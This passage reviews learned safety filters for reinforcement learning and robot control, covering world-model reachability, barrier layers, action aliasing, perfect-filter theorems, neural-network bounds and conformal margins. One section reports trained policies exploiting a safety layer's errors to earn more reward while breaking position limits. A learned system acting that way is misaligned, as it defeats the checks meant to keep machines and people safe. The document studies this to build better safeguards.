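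Their method starts with a world model, a set of neural networks that compress each camera image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predict how an action will change it. A classifier trained on labelled images gives safe latent states a positive score and failed ones a negative score. This score is $\ell$ in the discounted reachability equation. The team then trains the value function and a safety policy entirely on sequences that the world model generates. Each sequence starts from a real image and lasts at most 25 steps in their driving task, because longer ones could drift away from anything in the data. This training requires no further real-world failures, although the world model needs varied initial data that includes some failures.

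The driving task allowed a comparison with an exact solution. A simulated car moves at a constant 1 metre per second, can turn at up to 1.25 radians per second, and must avoid a round obstacle of radius 0.5 metres. Its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres, so if it is heading straight for the obstacle's centre, a collision becomes unavoidable about half a metre from the obstacle's edge. The exact method used the car's position and heading, while the learned method used images and the heading, with a latent state of 544 numbers and a world model trained on 2,000 runs of random actions.

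Nakamura and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.984 for detecting unsafe states (a perfect detector, with no misses or false alarms, scores 1). Their layer reduced safety failures by 63.6 per cent compared with a policy trained by imitation alone, so more than a third of the failures remained. On a real robot arm, it corrected a human operator's movements that would have spilled the sweets, and it still worked when the team changed the colour of the bag and the background. The team says that even a perfectly trained value function would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

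The value function can't detect some of the world model's errors. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a world model can predict plausible but false futures where it lacks data. In one of its examples, a robot's training data contain no cases of it entering the failure region. If the model then predicts a safe outcome for a dangerous action, the value function learns to permit that action.

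The latent state can also omit details the layer needs to judge safety. If an image of an open bag and an image of a closed bag produce the same latent state, the layer has to treat them alike, so it will either allow spills or block harmless movements. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures how much unnecessary caution this forces on a layer, and compares designs that use the safety labels at different points. A designer can add the labels to the world model's training, so that its latent state is more likely to keep the relevant details, or train a separate encoder on the labels alone. According to the same paper, researchers have also learned barrier functions on latent states, where the same problem arises.

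The methods so far each learn one fixed failure set. *AnySafe* (2025) instead lets an operator specify the constraint at run time with an image of the outcome to avoid. During training, the method draws images from the world model's data and treats each as a possible constraint. The layer therefore doesn't need retraining for every new constraint, but the latent state must preserve whatever information might distinguish any future failure.

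### Learning the cost of future corrections

*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) keeps a hand-written barrier condition as a strict constraint and learns only to predict how much the layer will have to correct actions later, so the learned prediction does not decide what is safe. An ordinary barrier layer makes the smallest correction at each step, but several small corrections can add up to more than a single early correction.

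The cost of a correction is its squared size, $\ell(s,a) = \|a - a_{\text{prop}}\|^2$. (This $\ell$ is unrelated to the one in the reachability equation.) A neural network $W(s)$ estimates the smallest total cost of future corrections that keep to the barrier condition. The layer then solves

$$\min_{a,\,\xi}\ \tfrac12\|a - a_{\text{prop}}\|^2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,\xi^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W(s') - W(s) + \ell(s,a) \le \xi,\quad \xi \ge 0,$$

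with the barrier condition as a further constraint. The left-hand side of the learned constraint is the estimated extra cost of choosing this action instead of the best one. The slack $\xi$ lets the layer accept that cost at a price.

Because the slack has no upper limit, the learned constraint can never rule out an action that satisfies the barrier condition. If $W$ is badly wrong, the layer makes corrections that are too large or badly timed, which affects performance, but each action still satisfies the barrier condition. Autenrieb and colleagues prove that the system therefore stays in the barrier's set however inaccurate the network is.

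They tested the layer on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly past two spheres. In one run, the proposed first action satisfied the barrier condition, so the ordinary layer left it unchanged. The new layer made a correction that cost 0.72 immediately and lowered the estimated future cost by 0.70. Over 100 starting points, the average total cost of corrections fell from 200.5 to 101.3. Planning 15 steps ahead reduced it further, to 83.8, but took 25 milliseconds per step instead of 3.3. The network's estimates at the starting points were off by 1.6 on average and by 20.6 in the worst case, but every run was safe. The ordinary layer had no violations either, so the main evidence for the new layer's safety is the proof.

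The network also learns the cost for one fixed controller, but the policy keeps changing during reinforcement learning, so the estimate would go out of date. By the same proof, an outdated estimate would waste effort without making the system less safe.

The proof assumes that the equations of motion are exact and that every state in the barrier's set has an action that satisfies the condition. The second assumption fails for some states in the team's example, where the barrier is the clearance minus 0.6 seconds times the approach speed. Suppose the quadrotor is flying straight at a sphere at 4 metres per second, with 2.4 metres of clearance, and can brake at no more than 3.2 metres per second squared in that direction. The barrier is zero, so the state is in the set. Even with full braking and air resistance, the barrier falls to −0.14 at the next step, so no available action satisfies the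 condition.

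## Training a policy behind a safety layer

A safety layer affects what a policy learns as well as what the machine does. The policy's reward depends on the corrected action, so proposing an unsafe action may not reduce the reward, and an error in the layer may increase it.

The policy and the layer often work badly together if a designer tries to avoid these problems by training the policy alone in a simulator and adding the layer afterwards. On a driving task in *FAITH*, a policy trained without the layer and then run with it earned less than half the reward of one trained behind it (9.0 against 19.2).

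Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, found much the same in a simulated game between two four-legged robots. Each robot tried to reach the other's end of the field, and lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Adding a learned layer to four policies that had already been trained raised their share of games without a violation by 3 to 22 percentage points, but changed their win rates by less than 8 points. In a second game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the layer to the best of these policies cut its win rate from 68 to 46 per cent without making it safer. Policies trained behind the layer won about 77 per cent of games in both versions. The team attributes the difference to the layer repeatedly interrupting the other policies because they kept proposing unsafe actions.

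### Two places for the layer

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) compares two ways of training a policy behind a safety layer. Both use a critic, here a network that predicts the total future reward after an action (a safety critic predicts cost instead).

The designer can treat the safety layer as part of the environment, which requires no changes to the training algorithm. The algorithm stores the proposed action with the reward and next state that followed the corrected action, so the critic learns the value of proposing an action, including the effect of any correction.

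The designer can also make the layer the last step of the policy. The critic then trains on the corrected action and learns the value of carrying it out. To update the policy, the algorithm passes gradients back through the layer:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi(s)\;\nabla_a \Phi(s,a)\;\nabla_{a^*} Q(s,a^*)\big],$$

where $\theta$ are the weights of the policy $\pi$, $a$ is its proposal, $\Phi$ is the layer, $a^* = \Phi(s,a)$ is the corrected action and $Q$ is the critic. The middle factor describes how the corrected action changes when the proposal changes. Computing it with a general-purpose solver made training about 4 to 12 times slower in the team's tests.

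The choice makes no difference for some algorithms, such as A2C, which has a policy that samples actions at random and a critic that scores states, not actions. A2C makes a proposed action more likely if the reward that followed was higher than the critic predicted. Markgraf and colleagues prove that this update is identical in both arrangements.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) explains that an algorithm like A2C has to store the proposed action because it learns only from its current policy's own actions. Algorithms that can learn from another policy's data may instead store the corrected action, as if an expert had chosen it. A cost model that keeps learning needs the corrected action with either kind of algorithm, so it makes sense to record both actions.

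### Action aliasing

Suppose a ball's action has two entries between −1 and 1, and a wall on the right limits the first entry to at most 0.4. Projection turns the proposals (0.6, 0.2), (0.8, 0.2) and (1, 0.2) into the same corrected action, (0.4, 0.2). The ball moves the same way and earns the same reward each time, so the reward doesn't indicate that the first proposal was closest to being safe. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. At a flat boundary, projection gives the same corrected action for all unsafe proposals on a line perpendicular to the boundary. At a corner, it does so for a wedge of proposals.

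Aliasing does the most harm when the best action lies inside the safe region. Suppose the total future reward after carrying out an action is

$$-(a_1 - 0.2)^2 - (a_2 - 0.6)^2,$$

which is highest at (0.2, 0.6), and the policy currently proposes (0.9, 0.2).

When the layer is part of the environment, an accurate critic's estimate doesn't change with the first entry above 0.4, and its slope at the proposal is (0, 0.8). Training therefore raises the second entry to 0.6 but leaves the first at 0.9. The layer then sends (0.4, 0.6), which earns −0.04 instead of the best possible 0. Random exploration is unlikely to help. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, the first entry would have to move five standard deviations to fall below 0.4, which has a chance of about three in ten million.

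With the layer in the policy, the critic's slope at the corrected action (0.4, 0.2) is (−0.4, 0.8), which correctly indicates that the first entry should be smaller. But the derivative of a projection onto one flat boundary is

$$\nabla_a \Phi = I - \frac{g g^\top}{g^\top g},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $g$ is the vector of sensitivities. Multiplying by this matrix removes the part of the slope that points along $g$. Here $g$ points along the first entry, so the slope becomes (0, 0.8) and the policy gets stuck in the same place as before. At a corner in two dimensions, the derivative is zero and the policy gets no gradient at all.

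Markgraf and colleagues argue that aliasing, where the layer maps different proposed actions to the same safe action, is worse when the layer is part of the policy. The layer's derivative then always removes the gradient in directions where changing the proposal doesn't change the safe action. When the layer is part of the environment, that gradient vanishes completely only if the critic is exact. A neural network critic fitted to data may slope gently where the true value is flat, and that slope may be enough to bring the proposal back toward the safe set.

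### Penalizing corrections

When the layer is part of the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract $w\|a - a^*\|^2$ from the reward whenever the layer changes an action, where $w$ is a weight. In the example with $w = 1$, a first entry of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.5² = 0.25, and the slope of the penalty moves the entry back towards 0.4. Once the proposal is safe, the penalty is zero and the slope of the reward moves the entry on to 0.2. A fixed penalty for every correction would not move the entry towards 0.4, because it would be the same at 0.6 and at 1. In experiments with a quadrotor, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results by penalizing the squared distance.

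In principle, the penalty need not reduce performance, because the policy can always avoid it by proposing the corrected action itself. But the penalty's weight makes a large difference in practice, as the test results below show.

A reward penalty doesn't solve the problem when gradients pass through the layer, because the layer's derivative still removes the same part of the slope. One alternative is to add the squared distance directly to the policy's training loss. In the example, this brings the first entry back only to 0.4, because the distance is zero at the boundary. Markgraf and colleagues suggest training a second critic on proposed actions to predict the sum of all future penalties. Because its prediction includes penalties for corrections at later steps, it can move the policy into the interior of the safe region.

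The remedies were tested on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a quadrotor, steering a point robot past obstacles, and running a battery and heat pump in a building that had to stay between 18 and 24 °C. The safety layer used safe sets computed from known equations, so it had no learned part. The table gives average returns (total rewards) for TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm with a critic that scores actions. Values closer to zero are better, and each remedy's result is for the best of the four weights tried.

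| Task | Environment, no remedy | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, distance in the loss | Policy, second critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Point robot | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the layer in the policy gave clearly worse results on the last three tasks, where some training runs failed to converge. Both remedies for that arrangement improved the results on all four tasks. The comparison slightly favors the remedies, because the weight for each was chosen from four options and results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 20 for the point robot.

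The reward penalty was less reliable. On the pendulum, a weight of 2 lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5, even though the layer had hardly ever intervened there. On the point robot's task with A2C, a weight of 1 raised corrections per episode from 57 to 100, although the penalty is meant to reduce them, and lowered the return from −19 to −50.

### The perfect filter

Aliasing can stop a policy from finding the best safe behavior, but that behavior may still be available behind the layer. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that it is, if the layer is what the paper calls a perfect filter. In every state of the safe set, a perfect filter meets two conditions:

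- whatever the policy proposes, the corrected action keeps the system in the safe set;
- any proposal that would keep the system in the safe set passes unchanged.

The theorem has three parts. First, the system never leaves the safe set during training, whatever the policy proposes. Second, an algorithm proven to converge on ordinary problems also converges behind the filter. Third, if a policy's return behind the filter is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, the policy and filter together come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return that any always-safe policy can achieve.

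The system stays in the safe set because each episode starts there and every corrected action keeps it there. The filter and the plant together form an ordinary environment with fixed rules and bounded rewards, so the existing convergence proofs still apply.

The third part compares two equations for the best achievable value of a state. Behind the filter $\Phi$, the best value satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big\{ r\big(s,\Phi(s,a)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\},$$

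where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the state that follows the corrected action. For a policy that may choose only safe actions, it satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\}.$$

The first condition means that $\Phi(s,a)$ is always a safe action, and the second means that the policy can take any safe action by proposing it. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same set of actions. With a discount factor below 1, such an equation has only one solution, so the two best values are equal.

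The theorem assumes that every episode starts in the safe set. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues ensure this by drawing random starting states and discarding any from which their layer can't find a safe plan. The theorem also assumes that the layer never changes, which excludes layers that keep learning alongside the policy. The convergence result depends on a convergence proof for the underlying algorithm, and algorithms with large neural networks usually have no such proof.

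### Two approximate filters in Safety Gymnasium

The team behind the theorem tested it on two driving tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks. In Goal, a car drives to a fixed point among four pillars inside a square wall. In Circle, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a wall. For each task, the team built two layers from a learned backup policy and a learned reachability value function:

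- The value layer calls the backup when the value function predicts danger.
- The rollout layer simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup, and accepts the proposal only if the car slows almost to a halt without a violation.

Over five random seeds, the rollout layer had no violations in either task. The value layer had some, but fewer than either an algorithm with a budget on total cost or an ordinary algorithm whose episodes ended at the first violation. Policies trained behind either layer finished with returns at least as high as those of the two algorithms. In Circle, the rollout layer led to the highest return and the fastest learning, probably because the fast driving that earns reward there would otherwise have taken the car into the wall.

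The rollout layer kept the car safe because it could run the simulator itself, which a designer can't do with a real system. It may also have blocked some safe actions, because it rejected any action from which its backup couldn't stop in time, even if a better backup could have. The value layer let some unsafe actions through because of errors in its network. The team also tuned that layer's threshold for each task by comparing returns and violations across several settings, which would be risky on real equipment.

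The violation counts cover the driving policy's training, which lasted 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle. They exclude the 2 million simulated steps used to train the backup and value function.

### Rewards for finding the layer's errors

A policy trained behind a safety layer learns to maximize reward using the actions the layer allows. If the layer blocks some safe actions, the best achievable return may fall. If it allows some unsafe actions, a policy that uses them may earn a higher return than any safe policy, in which case training pushes the policy towards them.

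Suppose the policy in the server hall can also choose between two airflow patterns. With the first, the cost model is exact, and the layer allows a cut in fan speed of 16 points. With the second, the model predicts 0.3 °C too low, so the layer allows a cut of 22 points and the hall reaches 27.3 °C. If the second pattern makes up 1 per cent of the logs, the model's average error across the logs is only 0.003 °C. But this pattern saves more electricity, so the policy learns to always use it, and every step violates the temperature limit.

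*FAITH* includes an experiment that comes close to testing this. A cart on a line can accelerate by at most 1 and has to stay within a distance of 1 from the centre, but it earns the most reward at a distance of 2. The table shows the results of training a policy behind each of six layers. The best possible safe return is −219.4.

| Layer | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −219.4 | 100% |
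| Simplified model, cautious setting | −241.4 | 99.95% |
| Simplified model, permissive setting | −187.5 | 0% |
| Learned, normal weight on safety | −220.6 | 100% |
| Learned, half the weight | −220.5 | 99.99% |
| Learned, a quarter of the weight | −208.2 | 0.01% |

The policy trained behind the exact layer reached the best safe return, as the theorem predicts. The layer based on the simplified model ignores the limit on acceleration. In its permissive setting, it would normally allow a speed of three times the remaining distance. At a distance of 0.5 from the position limit, it would allow a speed of 1.5, from which the cart needs a distance of about 1.1 to stop. The policies trained behind this layer and the weakest learned layer earned more than any safe policy can, and they broke the position limit in almost every episode.

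These results are consistent with a policy exploiting the layer's errors, though *FAITH* doesn't describe them that way. The reward encouraged the policy to move the cart towards the limit in every episode, so the policy didn't have to search for a weakness. The experiment therefore can't show whether training would lead a policy to rare situations in which an otherwise accurate layer is wrong. To test that directly, a team could freeze a learned layer and compare its errors on actions from an early policy with its errors on actions from a fully trained one. Neither *FAITH* nor *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* reports this comparison.

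Exploitation also requires that the policy lose no more reward from a violation than it gains. The cart's episodes continued after it crossed the limit, whereas in the Safety Gymnasium tasks a violation ended the episode and any further reward. This may have helped to keep violations rare behind the value layer. A designer can get a similar effect by keeping a reward penalty for measured violations alongside the layer. These measures don't prevent every violation. In the games designed by Wu and colleagues, a violation meant immediate defeat, but robots trained behind the learned layer still committed one in 10 to 12 per cent of games. The team extends the perfect-filter theorem to two-player games, but describes guarantees for imperfect filters as an open question.

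### Running the policy without its layer

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn, citing earlier work, that a policy may come to depend on the safety layer and perform badly without it. They don't consider this a problem as long as the layer stays on. The dependence would matter if the layer's software crashed or an operator switched it off.

Neither Markgraf and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues ran their trained policies with the layer removed, but the number of corrections gives some indication of how much a policy depends on its layer. With TD3 and the layer in the environment, the quadrotor trained without a penalty needed 194 corrections per test episode, out of what appear to be 200 steps. Without the layer, it would carry out an unsafe action at almost every step. The highest penalty weight reduced the corrections to 46. The best action in this task is usually safe, so the policy trained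 without a penalty would have given up little reward by proposing safe actions. Aliasing is a more likely explanation for its unsafe proposals than reward, since the policy had no incentive to bring them back inside the safe region.

With a penalty weight of 1, the layer's corrections to the building policy fell from 17 per episode to none. Since the layer changed none of its actions on the test days, the policy would have kept the building within its limits on those days without the layer. Its return fell from −16.1 to −23.1.

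## Bounding and verifying the layer's error

A safety layer's margin must cover its error at the actions a trained policy proposes, and the average error on the training data doesn't show how large that error is. Several methods therefore provide a proven worst-case bound on the error or measure it on held-out data. Some of these bounds apply only to the fitted model, while others also apply to the plant under further assumptions.

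### Worst-case limits on a neural network

Hu and colleagues bound the output of a network that predicts a robot's motion. Each neuron computes a weighted sum $x$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0,x)$. The kink at zero makes an exact search for the best safe action slow, because the solver may have to consider both cases for every neuron. Their method replaces each neuron with simple limits on its output. If $x$ can range from $l$ to $u$, with $l < 0 < u$, then

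$$\max(0,x) \le \frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l},$$

which is the straight line between the two ends of the range. The output is also at least 0 and at least $x$. The software works through the network layer by layer and ends with an upper limit $\bar\phi(s,a)$ on the straight-line estimate of the safety function $\phi$, which is positive in unsafe states. The controller then enforces

$$\bar\phi(s,a) + \zeta \le \max\{0,\ \phi(s) - \omega\,dt\},$$

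where $\zeta$ is the bound on the curvature error, $dt$ is the length of a step, and $\omega$ is a rate chosen by the designer. From a safe state, the next state must also be safe. From an unsafe state far from the boundary, $\phi$ must fall by at least $\omega\,dt$ per step, so the robot becomes safe again in a finite time.

Suppose a one-neuron network predicts a signal of $0.80 + 0.2\max(0,a)$ for actions $a$ from −1 to 1. The limit is 0.90 and $\zeta$ is 0.01.

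| Limit on the neuron | Upper limit on the signal, without $\zeta$ | Largest permitted action |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact network) | $0.80 + 0.2\max(0,a)$ | 0.45 |
| Straight line | $0.90 + 0.1a$ | −0.10 |
| Quadratic curve | $0.80 + 0.05(a+1)^2$ | 0.34 |

The straight line permits only actions that are safe for the network, but it also rules out many safe ones. Hu and colleagues offer the quadratic curve as a tighter alternative, although it makes the search harder. For a network with three layers of 100 neurons, one version of their controller took 0.008 seconds per step with straight lines and 0.72 seconds with quadratic curves, which was slower than the exact solver's 0.26 seconds. With four layers, the quadratic version took under 3 seconds, while the exact solver takes minutes.

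A safe bound is of little use if no action satisfies it. To prevent this, the team adjusts the safety function in advance until every sampled state has an acceptable action with some slack. They prove that the states between the samples then have one too, provided that the slack is at least

$$k_\phi\,(2\delta + 2\Delta_f\,dt + k_f\,\delta\,dt).$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest sample, $k_\phi$ and $k_f$ limit how fast the safety function and the network can change, and $\Delta_f$ is the largest gap between the network and its simplified version. The robot has four state variables: two positions from −10 to 10, a speed from −2 to 2, and a heading. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 gives $\delta = 0.1$ and has about 100 million points. With $k_\phi = 1$, the slack must be at least 0.2, which is large compared with the 0.5 distance the robot must keep from an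 obstacle. Halving the spacing would require 16 times as many points.

The tested controller also departs from the proof because Hu and colleagues approximate the upper limit $\bar\phi$ by sampling, and the highest sample can be lower than the true maximum.

Even a perfect implementation would prove only that the network's predictions are safe. In the example, the exact network permits an action of 0.45. If the plant's true coefficient is 0.25 instead of 0.2, that action raises the signal to 0.91 even without the curvature error, which is a violation but doesn't contradict the proof. If a designer knows that the true next state is always within a distance $\Gamma$ of the prediction, adding $k_\phi\Gamma$ to the left-hand side of the constraint would extend the guarantee to the plant. $\Gamma$ has to come from measurements of the plant because it can't be calculated from the network.

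### A certificate for a learned quadratic program

A predictive safety filter is a layer that plans several steps ahead. It finds the smallest change to the proposed action for which some sequence of later actions keeps the plant within its limits and brings it to a set of states known to be safe. If the plant is linear, with $s' = As + Ba$, this problem is a quadratic program, but writing it down requires knowing $A$ and $B$.

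Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, keep the form of this program and learn its constraints. At each step their filter solves

$$\min_y\ \tfrac12 y^\top P y + q^\top y \quad \text{subject to} \quad Hy + Ws + b \ge 0,$$

where $y$ lists the planned actions. The matrix $P$ and the vector $q$ measure the change to the proposed action, and training sets $H$, $W$ and $b$. A standard solver repeats linear calculations and replaces negative numbers with zero, which is also what a neural network does. The team therefore treats about ten iterations of the solver as a network (an "unrolled" solver) and trains it by reinforcement learning. The reward penalizes violations and changes to the proposed action. Training needs no equations for the plant, which is why they call the filter model-free.

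The structure allows a check after training that would be harder for an ordinary network. Let the safe set be all states with $Gs \le c$, so that each row of $G$ describes one flat side. The filter keeps the plant in this set if

$$\max_{s,\,a_{\text{prop}},\,i}\ \big[G(As + Ba^*) - c\big]_i \le 0,$$

where $s$ can be any state in the set, $a_{\text{prop}}$ can be any proposed action, $a^*$ is the filter's output and $i$ picks out a side. The output is itself the solution of an optimization problem. Yin and colleagues replace that problem with its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the same test that gives the closed-form correction for one constraint. The result is a single problem, but a hard one to solve exactly, so they propose a relaxation that gives an upper limit on the maximum. If the upper limit is zero or less, the next state is in the safe set, and so is every state after it. If it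 is positive, the check is inconclusive.

The certificate has several conditions:

- The plant is exactly linear, and the designer knows $A$ and $B$. Training can do without them, but the check can't.
- The deployed filter runs its solver until it converges, instead of stopping after ten iterations.
- The learned program has a solution for every state in the safe set. The check skips any state without one, so a program that never had a solution would pass.
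- The safe set has flat sides, and some action can keep the plant inside it from every state.

The last condition rules out the obvious choice of set for one of the team's test systems. In that system, the position and velocity must each stay between −0.5 and 0.5, and the next position is the current position plus the velocity. If both are 0.5, the next position is 1 whatever the filter does. A designer would first have to find a smaller set that avoids such states. The check also leaves out the limits on the action, so clipping the filter's output could invalidate the result.

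The check runs only once, before deployment, but the problem it solves is fairly large. For this two-variable system and a four-sided set, the problem has 41 unknowns, and a common form of the relaxation would need a matrix with 903 rows.

Yin and colleagues report no certificate for any filter they trained, so the evidence for those filters comes from simulation. They simulated a cart balancing a pole and added random noise to the controller's actions. At the highest noise level, 85 per cent of steps were unsafe without a filter, 9.6 per cent with an ordinary neural network as the filter, and none with the learned quadratic program. A conventional predictive filter failed because its solver found no acceptable plan.

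These results come from 100 episodes per setting. If none of 100 independent episodes has a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 3 per cent of episodes, at 95 per cent confidence. The conventional filter was also at a disadvantage because it used a linear approximation of a nonlinear simulator. A softened version of it could have continued to return actions. With no noise, the conventional filter changed the controller's actions about a thousand times less than the learned filter, as measured by squared distance. The certificate couldn't cover the cart and pole because their true motion is nonlinear.

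The learned filter needed about 60,000 arithmetic operations per step on this task, compared with 2.2 million for the conventional filter, though running the solver to convergence would presumably take more. Yin and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and tests on real equipment to future work.

### A policy that is affine near the limit

Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *POLICEd RL*, build the constraint into the policy instead of using a safety layer. They place a buffer in front of the limit and train the policy so that, anywhere in the buffer, its action stops the system from moving closer to the limit. Because the policy is affine (linear plus a constant) inside the buffer, it needs checking only at the buffer's corners, whereas an ordinary neural network would need checking at a great many points.

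A network of $\max(0,x)$ neurons is affine over any region where no neuron's sum changes sign. Each sum in the first layer is linear in the state, so if it has the same sign at every corner of a flat-sided buffer, it has that sign throughout. The training method adds a constant to any sum whose sign varies. For example, if a neuron's sums at four corners are −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, adding 0.2 leaves none of them negative. The same method works for later layers. After training, the constants become part of the network's weights, so the policy takes no longer to run.

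The proof compares the plant with an affine model. Let $y$ be the constrained quantity, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error of the best affine model of its rate of change $\dot y$, over all states in the buffer and all actions. The requirement is $\dot y \le -2\varepsilon$ at every corner. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$:

1. The plant's true rate is at most −0.2 at each corner, so the affine model's rate there is at most −0.1.
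2. The policy and the model are both affine, so the model's rate at any point in the buffer is a weighted average of its rates at the corners, and is also at most −0.1.
3. The true rate differs from the model's by at most 0.1, so it is at most 0 everywhere in the buffer.

The quantity therefore can't rise inside the buffer, so the system can't cross the buffer to reach the limit. The designer needs only $\varepsilon$, not the affine model. If the controller acts in discrete steps, the buffer must also be too wide for the system to cross in one step.

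In one simulated test, Bouvier and colleagues required a pole on a cart to stop tilting further once it leaned between 0.1 and 0.2 radians. The buffer had 16 corners, and $\varepsilon$ was about 0.7. By episode 1,180, the policy had earned the maximum reward and met the corner condition everywhere. An ordinary policy trained with the same penalties also earned the maximum reward but never met the condition over the whole buffer. The number of corners in a box-shaped buffer doubles with each added state variable, so 20 variables would give about a million.

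The weak point is the estimate of $\varepsilon$, which must be at least as large as the true value for the proof to hold. The team gets this estimate by fitting an affine model to random samples from the buffer. An overestimate is safe but makes the corner condition harder to learn. The proof also assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and the same in use as in the samples. Sampling the real machine would satisfy the second assumption but would require random actions right next to the limit. The proof does not rule out violations during training.

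The action must also directly affect the rate of change of the constrained quantity. This holds for the pole's angular velocity but not for its angle. A follow-up paper, *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024), extends the proof to constraints on quantities like the angle by using the affine region to slow the system before it reaches the limit. That proof also assumes dynamics without randomness. The team tested the method on the pendulum and on a simulated space shuttle landing.

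### Setting the margin from ranked errors

Conformal prediction needs no bound on a network and no model of the plant. The designer keeps some data out of training, measures the model's errors on it, and sets the margin from their ranking. Suppose nine held-out steps from the server hall give these errors (true temperature minus prediction, in °C), in increasing order:

−0.14, −0.09, −0.05, −0.02, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.21

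If the next error comes from the same source as these nine, it is equally likely to fall into any of the ten positions around them: below the lowest, between two neighbours, or above the highest. It is therefore no larger than the eighth error with a probability of 8/10. A margin of 0.12 °C covers it with a probability of 80 per cent, and a margin of 0.21 °C with a probability of 90 per cent. In general, for a permitted failure rate $\alpha$ and $n$ held-out errors, the margin is the error with rank

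$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. In the server hall, the two margins allow cuts in fan speed of 13.6 and 11.8 points, compared with 16 without a margin.

The errors don't have to be normally distributed, and the model can be of any kind, but a low failure rate needs a lot of data. With nine errors and a failure rate of 5 per cent, the margin would have to be the tenth smallest error. There is no tenth error, so the only valid margin is infinite. A finite margin needs at least 99 errors for a rate of 1 per cent and 999 for a rate of 0.1 per cent.

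The probability that the margin covers the error is an average over all steps, not only those that the layer corrects. If the layer corrects 5 per cent of steps, a margin that covers 95 per cent of all errors could be too small on every corrected step. Calibrating only on steps near the limit would help if the logs contain enough of them.

The argument also requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the held-out errors and the new one is equally likely. A change of policy breaks this. Suppose 90 per cent of the logged steps are small cuts in fan speed, with errors of at most 0.12 °C, and the rest are large cuts, with errors around 0.30 °C. A margin of 0.12 °C covers 90 per cent of the logged steps. If a new policy makes large cuts 60 per cent of the time, the same margin covers only 40 per cent of its steps. Recalibrating on the new policy's data works until the policy changes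 again. Widening the margin can also change the errors, because it changes the corrected actions.

### Calibrating while the layer runs

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the margin after every step instead of assuming that the data stay the same. It replaces the fixed rate $\alpha$ with a working rate $\alpha_t$, which it updates by

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

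where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With a target of $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, each failure lowers the working rate by 0.04, which tends to widen the margin, and each success raises it by 0.01. The two balance at one failure in five steps. If the working rate starts at the target, the share of failures after $T$ steps differs from 0.2 by at most $17/T$, or 0.017 after 1,000 steps. This holds however the policy or plant changes.

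*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* applies the rule to a learned reachability layer that works from camera images. The layer's network $Q(s,a)$ predicts how safe an action is. After the action, the method, ACoFi, calculates a new value from the next image and records how far the prediction was too high. It ranks these errors to get a margin $q$, and allows the proposed action only if

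$$Q(s,a_{\text{prop}}) \ge q + \gamma v + (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s),$$

where $\ell(s)$ is the current safety score, $v$ is the lowest acceptable value at the next state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Otherwise a learned backup policy acts. After too many failures the margin becomes infinite, and the backup acts whatever the network predicts.

ACoFi's guarantee is weaker than it may appear. The new value comes from the same learned network, applied one step later, so if the network is too optimistic about both states by the same amount, ACoFi may record no error even as the car heads for a collision. Steps with an infinite margin automatically count as successes, although the proof doesn't show that the backup is safe. The paper also applies the failure rate to the steps on which the original policy acts, but this doesn't follow from the proof. If the backup acts on half of all steps, a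 20 per cent failure rate overall could mean 40 per cent on the other half.

The team tested the method on a simulated car that drives to a series of goals among obstacles. The table shows averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps. A step counts as unsafe if the learned value is negative, so the unsafe-step figures aren't counts of collisions.

| Layer | Unsafe steps | Steps under the backup | Goals reached |
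|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

With $\alpha = 0.5$, ACoFi had fewer than half as many unsafe steps as the fixed threshold, although the backup acted about equally often. The improvement seems to come from switching at better times rather than more often. The car reached about five times as many goals with no safety layer as it did with either kind.

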